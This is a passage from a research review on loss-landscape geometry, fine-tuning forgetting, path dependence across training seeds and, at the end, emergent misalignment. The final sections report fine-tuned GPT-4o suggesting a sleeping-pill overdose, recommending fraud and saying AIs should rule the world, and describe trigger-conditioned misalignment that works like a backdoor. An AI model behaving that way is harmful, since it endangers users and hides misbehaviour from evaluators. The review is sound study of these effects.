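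Fine-tuning can resemble either case. Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to one of its official fine-tuned versions, the scores behaved much as they did under random noise. The basin was narrower along the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Along the direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests, safety fell sharply while the other abilities stayed intact. A model can therefore leave the basin of one behaviour while remaining in the basins of others.

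### What a wide basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much performance later training can destroy. It applies to a smoothed model, whose score is the average over many noisy copies. Let $p_0$ be this average before training, σ the noise per weight, and d the distance that training moves the weights. The average afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

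where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and training moves the centre of the cloud by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that succeed from those that fail, and training moves the cloud straight towards it. The formula gives the share of the cloud that still lies on the good side.

With $p_0 = 0.9$ and σ = 0.003, roughly the values for safety in Qwen2.5-7B, moving the weights by 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 61%, and moving them by 0.006 leaves 24%. Real fine-tuning moves them much further. One pass over Alpaca at a typical learning rate moved them by 3.14, and the shortest run measured moved them by 0.071, about 24 times σ. The guarantee is practically zero at either distance because the noise tests each direction only to a distance of about 0.003.

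The group acknowledges that ordinary fine-tuning lies outside the guaranteed region, but argues that it is still safe because it avoids the worst directions. It proposes the damage from random noise as a practical upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning. Its own figures for a small model with 127 million weights count against that limit, at least for changes of equal length. Noise of 0.01 per weight raised the model's loss on its original text from 3.05 to 3.13, while fine-tuning on other web text raised it to 4.90 despite moving the weights only a hundredth as far.

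Deliberately widening the basin reduced forgetting. The group pretrained one model normally and another by computing each gradient at weights with random noise added. The second model had a slightly higher loss after pretraining (2.97 against 2.94) but a lower loss on the original text after fine-tuning on Alpaca (3.37 against 3.49). However, robustness to noise did not always predict less forgetting. Another method, which guards against steep directions, produced a model that was slightly less robust to moderate noise than the noise-trained model but forgot less when fine-tuning on web text moved its weights a short distance. This suggests that the few steep directions matter even when the average direction is flat.

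### How the surroundings change during pretraining

The loss landscape around a model also changes as it trains. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tracked these changes, mainly in models with 93 and 170 million weights, in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026). The steepest curvature jumped after the first update and then fell sharply, and the basin widened along random directions.

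This helps explain warmup, the practice of increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. In a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ, so a rate that is safe later can be too large early on, when the curvature is high. When Zhou's group shortened the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled.

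Later in the run, the random variation between batches mattered more. Batches of 0.49 million tokens led to wider basins, and batches of 7.8 million tokens led to narrower ones with lower loss. The group explains this with a formula for the probability of ending in basin i:

$$P(i)\propto \frac{e^{-L_i/\tau}}{\sqrt{\det H_i}}$$

$L_i$ is the loss at the bottom of the basin. det H is the product of the basin's curvatures, so the denominator is small for a wide basin. The noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

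Suppose basin A is so much wider than basin B that width alone makes A $e^{100}$ times as likely as B, but B's loss is 0.01 lower. At τ = 0.0002, the lower loss multiplies B's odds by only $e^{50}$, so training favours A. Dividing τ by 16 raises that factor to $e^{800}$, so training then favours B.

Under the formula, a 16-fold increase in batch size is equivalent to a 16-fold cut in the learning rate. In the experiments, these two changes gave nearly the same loss curves, as did a fourfold increase in batch size combined with a fourfold cut in the learning rate. Cutting only the learning rate by a factor of four gave a different curve. This is good evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls the loss late in training. It is weaker evidence that the ratio determines which basin a model ends up in, because the model could also move to a narrower part of one connected basin.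 The formula also assumes that the steps are extremely small and that training has had time to settle.

### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which on this account should leave the model in a narrower region and could affect later training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the weights becoming more sensitive to many kinds of change, including fine-tuning.

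In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the sensitivity to the falling learning rate. In many small networks, gradient descent moves into ever more sharply curved regions until the largest curvature reaches about 2/η, the limit of stability, where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubles that limit. Rofin et al. note that nobody has shown conclusively that language models behave this way, though several measurements are consistent with it.

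The learning rate of fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin's group fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on a dataset of assistant conversations, and compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss. The runs with higher learning rates had lost more of their ability on six general tasks, and their internal vectors had rotated further from those of the base model.

The proposed reason is that larger steps bring diminishing returns. In the group's measurements, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly. For example, if a step of size s rotates the vectors by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2, then a step of 0.1 rotates the vectors by about 1.05 units for each unit of improvement, and a step of 1 rotates them by 2. Reaching the same loss in large steps would change the model about twice as much as reaching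 it in small steps.

Other results link long pretraining with fragility. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports larger gradients when overtrained models go through a second stage of pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) finds that longer pretraining can make BERT-type models and OLMo less stable under fine-tuning.

The outcome also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) made the change from pretraining to fine-tuning gradual. With OLMo-1B, this reduced the harm from overtraining, and on one of two instruction datasets the best result came from the checkpoint with the most pretraining. Developers may therefore be able to avoid some of the harm without shortening pretraining.

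Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about long pretraining. The basin of their 127-million-weight model kept widening along random directions, and they suggest that extra pretraining might make a model more robust. Scale could explain the difference. They trained their model on roughly 160 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B was trained on well over 2,000, so a basin might widen for a long time and narrow later. The choice of directions cannot fully explain the difference, because Springer's group also reports greater sensitivity to changes other than fine-tuning.

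### Are there experts all around a pretrained model?

Basin width describes what happens under most random changes, but a few random changes could also improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for them by adding noise of 0.005 per weight to Qwen2.5 models. They define solution density as the probability that a random change ε raises a score s by at least a margin m:

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

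This probability rose steadily with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The successful changes were specialised. When the researchers ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry, copies that did well on one task often did poorly on others. Gan and Isola conclude that a thicket of task experts surrounds a large pretrained model.

The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When the network was pretrained on many kinds of curve, adding noise to its weights produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a new line well. When it was pretrained only on straight lines, its predictions were already nearly perfect and noise added little variety. Without pretraining, noise barely changed the output. Varied training data therefore seem to matter for the effect, at least in this simple case.

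To use the experts, Gan and Isola make up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, score each on a small set of examples, keep the best 50 and choose the answer to each new question by a vote among them. This procedure, RandOpt, mostly matched or beat standard post-training, including the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, with the same amount of training computation. Answering a question takes 50 times as much computation, though Gan and Isola show that further training can compress the copies into one model. They attribute part of the improvement to better formatting of answers.

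Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then asked which parts of the procedure they required. Adding noise to only one block of the network's layers recovered much of the improvement on Countdown, a number puzzle. The group then left all the weights unchanged and altered only the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. Each member of the vote received its own random bias for every token in the vocabulary, which stayed the same for all questions:

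$$p_i(v\mid \text{context})\propto p(v\mid \text{context})\,e^{\sigma\epsilon_{i,v}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{i,v}$ is member i's random number for token v, and σ sets the size of the biases. If a member's exponent for "therefore" is 0.5, that member multiplies the odds of "therefore" by 1.65 wherever the word could occur. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, with the 50 best-scoring members taking a vote.

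The table shows the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in per cent. The comparison with ordinary voting samples the unchanged model repeatedly and involves no selection.

| Task | Single answer | Weight noise | Ordinary voting | Random output biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
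| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (coding) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| ROCStories | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

The biases did about as well as weight noise, although the group chose them from 1,000 candidates, compared with 5,000 for the noisy copies. In a test with equal numbers of candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better in three of the other six.

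Voting explains much of the gain. If 51 voters each have a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer out of two, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Selection contributes more when the model is weak, because it removes members that would mislead the vote. Selection can also favor a shortcut, as in the chemistry task, where the biases did well partly by making the model name the most common reaction type more often.

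RandOpt's final accuracy is therefore poor evidence for experts in weight space, since a model with fixed weights can reach the same accuracy. The measurements of density and specialisation are harder to dismiss, because they come from single noisy copies, without a vote. They show that random changes to the weights are more likely to raise a task score near a large model than near a smaller one.

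But a higher score need not mean greater skill. Dufour and colleagues point out that a small change in the weights affects the output mainly by shifting the logits. A copy that seems expert in mathematics might only have a stronger preference for the words or answer format that the test rewards. They do not rule out more useful structure around pretrained weights. One could look for it by checking whether single noisy copies still beat single biased ones when answer format cannot affect the score.

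### LoRA and the constant shift

Ordinary fine-tuning searches for a useful change by gradient descent instead of guessing. A common economical form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536. The update can respond to only eight directions in the matrix's input, but it can still treat one question differently from another.

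Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much of LoRA's effect depends on the question. Let z be the vector that enters a weight matrix for a particular question, and μ the average of such vectors. What LoRA adds to the output then splits into two parts:

$$BAz = BA\mu + BA(z-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every question, and the second varies. Across 18 language models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of LoRA's improvement on average. But removing the constant part left 61% of the improvement, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. The constant part is therefore usually enough to produce most of the improvement, but the varying part can also produce much of it.

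The group then trained a constant directly with a "shift adapter," which adds one learned vector per layer to the model's internal vectors. Each layer's vector is the same for every question and token. Average accuracy over the 18 models and 17 tasks was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with LoRA at rank 8, and 0.620 for the original models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters and LoRA has 9.2 million.

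A constant addition can still affect each question differently, because the frozen layers above combine it with what they have computed about that question. Gröger and colleagues infer that the model already has the ability a task needs, and that adaptation mostly puts it to use. But some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer, and the accuracy comparison alone cannot rule this out. Training all the weights reached only 0.718, so this training procedure may also have suited small changes better than large ones.

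Unlike RandOpt, the shift adapter gives a single answer to each question, so voting cannot explain its gains. The shift also acts inside the network and is equivalent to changing a set of bias weights. The adapter is therefore better evidence than RandOpt that a very simple change can adapt a general model to a task.

But it is weak evidence of how densely such solutions surround the model, because gradient training found the shift. In 43,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.005 with any chosen direction, and even the best of 5,000 random vectors would reach only about 0.02. Random noise is therefore unlikely to work by matching the direction of the trained shift, so if thickets exist, many other directions must also help.

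The constant part of LoRA kept the least of the improvement, 74%, when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a new letter cipher or a table of word pairs. It kept 88% for four traits that included answering in a given language, persona or format. But a constant shift trained directly on an arbitrary rule did as well as LoRA, so a constant can also store new information. The base model already has most of what it needs for traits, and one direction is often enough to make it show a persona or style consistently.

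## How seeds, data order and timing lead runs apart

Adding noise to a finished model's weights shows what nearby models are like. But a run with a different seed would have ended at different weights, perhaps with different tendencies. Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the route training took, and not only on the data, architecture and loss.

### Testing whether two runs share a basin

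Researchers can test whether two runs ended in the same basin by measuring the loss barrier between them. They mix the two models' weights in different proportions and compare each mixture's loss with a straight line between the models' own losses. If the models have losses of 0.40 and 0.50, the line is at 0.45 halfway between them, so an equal mixture with a loss of 0.90 is 0.45 above the line. If no mixture has a noticeably higher loss than the line, the models have linear mode connectivity, and researchers usually treat them as being in the same basin.

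A barrier does not prove that two models behave differently. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,b_1x)+a_2\max(0,b_2x)$$

With $a_1=b_1=1$ and $a_2=b_2=-1$, the output always equals x. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged but moves the network to a different point in weight space. Halfway between the two versions, all four weights are zero, and so is the output. If the task is to return x for inputs of 1 and −1, the squared error rises from 0 to 1 by that midpoint. Large networks allow a huge number of such swaps, so researchers often search for a reordering that lines up one network's units with the other's before they measure the barrier.

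*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that linear connectivity typically requires either this kind of reordering or a shared early part of training. With text, reordering may not be enough. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports no linear connectivity between fully re-initialised transformers on three text datasets, despite an extensive search over seeds and orderings of the attention heads. A failed search is weak evidence, though, because a suitable ordering may exist that nobody tried. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that widening a model makes linear connectivity significantly more likely.

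### One pretrained model, two strategies

In the best-known case in language models, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies scored about the same on new MNLI examples but differed widely on HANS, a set of pairs that exposes shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only compares the words will judge that it does.

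Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for this difference in the loss landscape in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Every model started from the same pretrained BERT, and the seed fixed only the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples. The researchers took the five models that resisted the word-overlap shortcut best and the five that resisted it worst, and mixed their weights in pairs. Mixing two models from the same group raised the loss little, whether the group was good or bad at HANS. Mixing models from different groups revealed a barrier, where the loss rose even on ordinary MNLI examples.

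The plain barrier can miss a ridge when the loss dips on both sides of it. Suppose the loss along the line starts at 1, dips to 0, climbs to 0.8, dips to 0 again and ends at 1. The loss never exceeds 1, so the plain barrier is zero, even though a ridge of 0.8 separates the dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, to sort the models into two clusters. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

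Models in both clusters tended to use shortcuts. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammar but tended to accept any statement that forms a grammatical unit of the first sentence. Such a model would wrongly infer "The dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat ran." Models in the smaller cluster treated sentences as unordered sets of words. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so this isn't a perfectly clean example of equally accurate models using different shortcuts.

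More fine-tuning would probably not have changed most models' strategy. The group also tracked models during fine-tuning on another dataset, made up of paired questions from Quora. Shortcut models near the border between the clusters drifted towards the better cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

However, Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which curved paths of nearly constant loss generally join trained networks, so a low-loss path probably connects the basins by going around the ridge. Models within one basin can also behave differently. Loss on HANS fell towards the middle of the line between two word-overlap models, so their basin contains models with lower HANS loss than the ones training found, although accuracy did not always improve.

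Some habits show no such split. Gröger and colleagues trained models to answer in French, German or Spanish in two ways, either from example answers or by copying the effect of a system prompt. In all 33 combinations of model and language, the mixture halfway between the two results still used the target language more than 87% of the time. Moving the same distance in a random direction never preserved the behaviour. Perhaps two basins appear only when several rules can succeed at a task, as in judging sentence pairs but not in answering in French.

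### When a small change separates two runs

Changing the random seed changes thousands of batches at once, which makes it hard to tell when runs separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, researchers trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered the copy's weights slightly, and then trained both on the same batches in the same order. Any loss barrier between the two networks at the end had to come from that alteration.

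In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same change made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. By the halfway point, only very large changes, equal to 10% of the network's initial scale, produced any barrier.

The landscape $L(w)=(w^2-1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1, illustrates why timing matters. A run that starts at w = 0.001 slides to 1. A shift of −0.002 before the first step moves the start to −0.001, and the run slides to −1 instead. If the same shift comes when the run has reached 0.5, the run still ends at 1. Real networks are more complicated, and the barriers and distances in the experiment did not grow exponentially, although the simplest theory of unstable systems predicts that they would.

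Reordering the units did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the two copies had learned different functions. A longer warmup and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the barrier for changes made at initialisation. Adam and weight decay, which developers commonly use for language models, made training less stable. These tests used image networks, so the result may not apply to language models.

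Pretrained networks tolerated far larger changes during fine-tuning than randomly initialized ones. More pretraining increased this tolerance in the image networks but sometimes reduced it in language models. The researchers fine-tuned MultiBERT, a BERT-type model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of five tasks. Longer pretraining also lowered stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo on school mathematics. The researchers speculate that MultiBERT had become brittle by overfitting its pretraining text after about 100 passes through it. They did not test this explanation, which is similar to the one for catastrophic overtraining.

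### What fifty pretraining runs have in common

All the models in the BERT experiments shared one pretraining run, whereas the PolyPythias runs vary the pretraining. Including the five original Pythia models, there are 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

Most of what van der Wal and colleagues measured hardly depended on the seed. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and all began to give non-random answers around step 1,000 of 143,000. Simple classifiers could also extract information about grammar and meaning from the models' internal vectors roughly equally well in every run.

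Individual answers were less stable. The group compared them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement between runs with different seeds peaked at a κ of about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on 62.5% of questions. The early peak may be explained if models early in training rely mostly on simple word counts, which hardly depend on the seed.

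Meanwhile, each run's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers. The runs with different seeds had therefore settled on different answers rather than switching among the same few. But these small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing.

The runs also varied a good deal on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues think the benchmarks are unreliable, with too few items and some poor ones, so they do not take this variation as evidence that some seeds produce more biased models.

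Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which has 410 million weights. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. To investigate, van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, to assign every checkpoint to one of five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in one direction, while the two outliers fell back into earlier ones. Their drop in performance coincided with a sharp fall in the variance of the weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A developer would notice failures like these, but an unusual habit in a healthy-looking run would be harder to find.

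Repeated runs are rarer for larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models with 3 billion weights benefit from a first stage of training on artificial sequences. With three seeds per method, the effect kept its direction and approximate size, except on recall of exact passages, which improved in two seeds and got slightly worse in the third.

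### A lottery that the loss does not reveal

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated pretraining 278 times, which was practical because their models and the world described in the training text were very small. That world is a flat map of 5,175 cities. The text consists of statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. It never states the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer their locations from seven kinds of geometric statement. Each run used the same six-layer transformer and data, and only the starting weights and data order changed.

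Fine-tuning then taught the models to give the signed angle between two lines, each drawn between two cities. In every training example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. The generalisation test mixed the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.06, and always choosing the most common angle gives 0.10.

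The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalisation, because models that had never seen a statement connecting the two groups could score up to 0.20. By that standard, 216 of the 278 runs failed, and only 15 scored 0.30 or more.

Loss did little to identify the runs that generalised best. Lower loss correlated with better generalisation (r = −0.41), but the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 runs from checkpoints with almost the same loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Accuracy on new questions within one group was no more useful, since the median run scored 0.89.

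The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining run. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the choice of pretraining run explained 90% of the variance in the scores. They had picked those seven to cover the whole range of scores, which inflates the figure. In a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining run explained 74%. The fine-tuning seed could still decide the outcome for models near the threshold, one of which scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31.

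Good starting weights alone don't seem to explain why some runs scored well. Yang and Park paired the starting weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine, which required 90 new pretraining runs. A run's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) nor how its data order did with other starting weights (r = 0.02). They interpret this as an interaction between starting weights and data order. It might equally be that training is so sensitive to small differences that any change at the start has the same effect as picking a new random seed.

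### Copying the representation and copying the behaviour

Yang and Park attribute the divergence between runs to differences in representation, the arrangement of cities in the model's internal vectors. A separate version of their experiment showed that a good arrangement is enough for good generalisation. Supplying the true coordinates to a model throughout training raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while coordinates shuffled between cities left it at 0.17.

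They then transferred a map from one of the best runs, the teacher, to a poor one. The poor model trained on ordinary pretraining text with an extra loss that pulled its fifth-layer vectors, $h_5$, towards the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{RD}}(\theta)=\big\|h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\big\|^2$$

This term stayed in place during fine-tuning. As a control, other copies of the poor models learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same text. The table gives accuracy on the mixed questions. No statement in the third model's pretraining data included cities from both groups.

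| Model receiving the transfer | Plain fine-tuning | Behaviour copied | Representation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor run 1 | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
| Poor run 2 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Run with separate groups | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

Copying the teacher's behaviour brought the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.060 to 0.026 nats in the first model and from 0.095 to 0.021 nats in the second. But the control copied behaviour only on pretraining text, where teacher and student already mostly agreed. It shows that agreement on that text doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, though copying the teacher's answers to angle questions might have worked.

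The transfer was also incomplete. Poor models reached about 0.28, far below the 0.90 reached with true coordinates. Without the extra loss during fine-tuning, one model reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, while the other stayed at 0.10. Across 274 teachers, a teacher's benefit correlated with how well it generalised itself when fine-tuning could not change its representation quickly (r = 0.70). In a test with 29 teachers, the benefit did not rise with the teacher's ordinary fine-tuning score (r = −0.21).

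Results from the model with separate groups also suggest that timing matters. When Yang and Park supplied the missing statements between the groups after pretraining, none of 25 runs generalised, whereas models that saw the two groups together from the start sometimes did. Unlike the late data, copying another model's representation could repair the map.

A test in language models used the ten public seeds of Pythia at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Fine-tuning taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in, which country each city was in, and how to name the country for 240 of the people. The models then had to name the countries of the other 160. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. The larger models include the two outlier runs that van der Wal and colleagues found, so some of their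 range may come from failed training.

In the smaller model, copying a strong seed's tenth-layer vectors raised the weakest seed from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that held the weak seed to its own original vectors reached only 0.26. In the larger model, which has 24 layers, copying from layers 20 and 22 beat this control in 22 of 24 settings, but copying from shallow layers did not help. Matching the teacher's outputs again left accuracy close to that of plain fine-tuning, even though the trained model then agreed with the teacher on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

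The Pythia experiment supports the claim that useful differences between seeds can lie in the representation. It does not show that the seed matters as much in language models as in the map world, where most runs failed. Yang and Park also did not identify what makes a representation good. Their best predictor, a simple readout of the answer from the pretrained model, placed only seven of the 15 best runs in its top 27.

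### How pretraining biases fine-tuning in theory

A simple network can show exactly how two models with the same pretraining loss come to fine-tune differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which the coefficient β of each input feature is essentially the product of a first-layer weight w and a second-layer weight v. If pretraining requires β = 4, then w = 4 with v = 1 works as well as w = 1 with v = 4. Before fine-tuning, v is reset to a new starting value, as when a developer attaches a new output layer. Each network keeps its w, so the feature is stronger in the first network than in the second.

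Many solutions usually fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the one that minimizes a penalty whose form depends on the scale of the starting weights. In three extreme cases, the penalty becomes a familiar sum. Suppose pretraining gave two features coefficients of 16 and 1, and fine-tuning has a single example with feature values (1, 2) and a target of 1.

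| Penalty | New coefficients | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert$: prefers few features | 0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| $\sum_i\beta_i^2$: spreads over all features | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $\sum_i\beta_i^2/\lvert\beta_i^{\text{pre}}\rvert$: prefers features used in pretraining | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.8 |

All three solutions fit the training example perfectly. The relative size of the two layers' starting weights and their overall size determine which solution training finds. Small starting weights that are larger in the first layer favour reusing old features. Very large starting weights make pretraining irrelevant. No setting fully favours both reusing old features and using few features, but intermediate settings partly favour both.

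The group also tested an image network pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two others. Smaller starting weights in the early layers generally improved fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, though the ordering of the settings was not always consistent. The theory does not explain Yang and Park's lottery, because every run there used the same scale of starting weights. In both cases, though, fine-tuning depends on how a model stores what it has learned, which its pretraining loss does not measure.

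### High or low path dependence

If path dependence is low, the data, architecture and loss largely determine the result. Pretraining a large model a second time would produce nearly the same tendencies, and a developer who wanted different tendencies would have to change the text or the method. If path dependence is high, the second model might respond differently to some situations even if its loss and benchmark scores were the same. A safety test on one model would be poor evidence about the next, and the same documents could have different effects depending on whether they came early or late in training.

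The regular phases of learning and similar scores of the PolyPythias runs are evidence of low path dependence. Larger models may show less of it, because their larger batches reduce the noise in each step and their additional training text rules out more alternative solutions. The influence of the starting weights can also fade during training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of image networks, concludes that the effect of the starting weights on performance depends on whether the rest of training preserves it.

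The BERT and map experiments support high path dependence, but only for questions the training data left open. Both sets of results are compatible if path dependence varies between tendencies. Common behaviour would then be much the same in every run, because the text determines it and the loss penalises departures from it. Seeds would matter more for rare situations and for tasks that require a model to combine facts it learned separately.

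Developers often derive many versions of a large model from one pretraining run, and every version would inherit the chance effects of that run. A habit could then appear with every fine-tuning seed and in every release, and look like an inevitable result of the training text, even though another pretraining run might not have produced it.

Only repeated pretraining at a realistic size can settle how often this happens. In the PolyPythias paper, van der Wal and colleagues mention a promising set of ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, which Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. The models' checkpoints were not public when the PolyPythias paper appeared.

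## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

A fine-tuning dataset usually covers one kind of task and doesn't specify how the model should behave on others. Training on it can still change that other behaviour, though developers tend to assume it won't. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to recommend fraud to people who wanted money and to name Hitler as an inspiring historical figure. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset.

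### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples in which each answer contained a security flaw and no warning. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When a user said they were bored, the fine-tuned model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should rule the world, an answer reprinted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

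The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley's group also trained several comparison models:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| The same requests with secure code | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching purposes | No misalignment in the original tests |
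| Only 500 different insecure examples | Little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Strong misalignment with the trigger, normal behaviour without it |
| Examples that make the model comply with harmful requests ("jailbroken") | Far fewer refusals, but less misalignment in several tests |

The secure-code model shows that training on code is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The teaching examples contain the same insecure answers as the main dataset but don't cause it, so the insecure code alone is not enough either. The jailbroken model suggests that emergent misalignment is more than losing the habit of refusing.

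Some of the same researchers later found that the teaching examples could also cause misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on these examples. The model gave misaligned answers to a significant extent when the researchers added a statement to the test questions that the task was for educational purposes.

The same thing happened when the group mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the usual test. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. In another dataset, recipes contained poison only if they contained fish. After training on this mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o always answered "I feel bored on a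 road trip" normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

An evaluation without such cues can therefore miss the effect. The comparison between the main dataset and the teaching examples still matters, because models trained on them behaved differently on the same ordinary questions. But it now shows only that the user's request changed where the misalignment appeared, not that the request prevented it.

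### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and compared their average alignment scores. GPT-4o showed the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it significantly with both random seeds, and three others did with one. Larger models tended to show a larger effect (r = 0.67).

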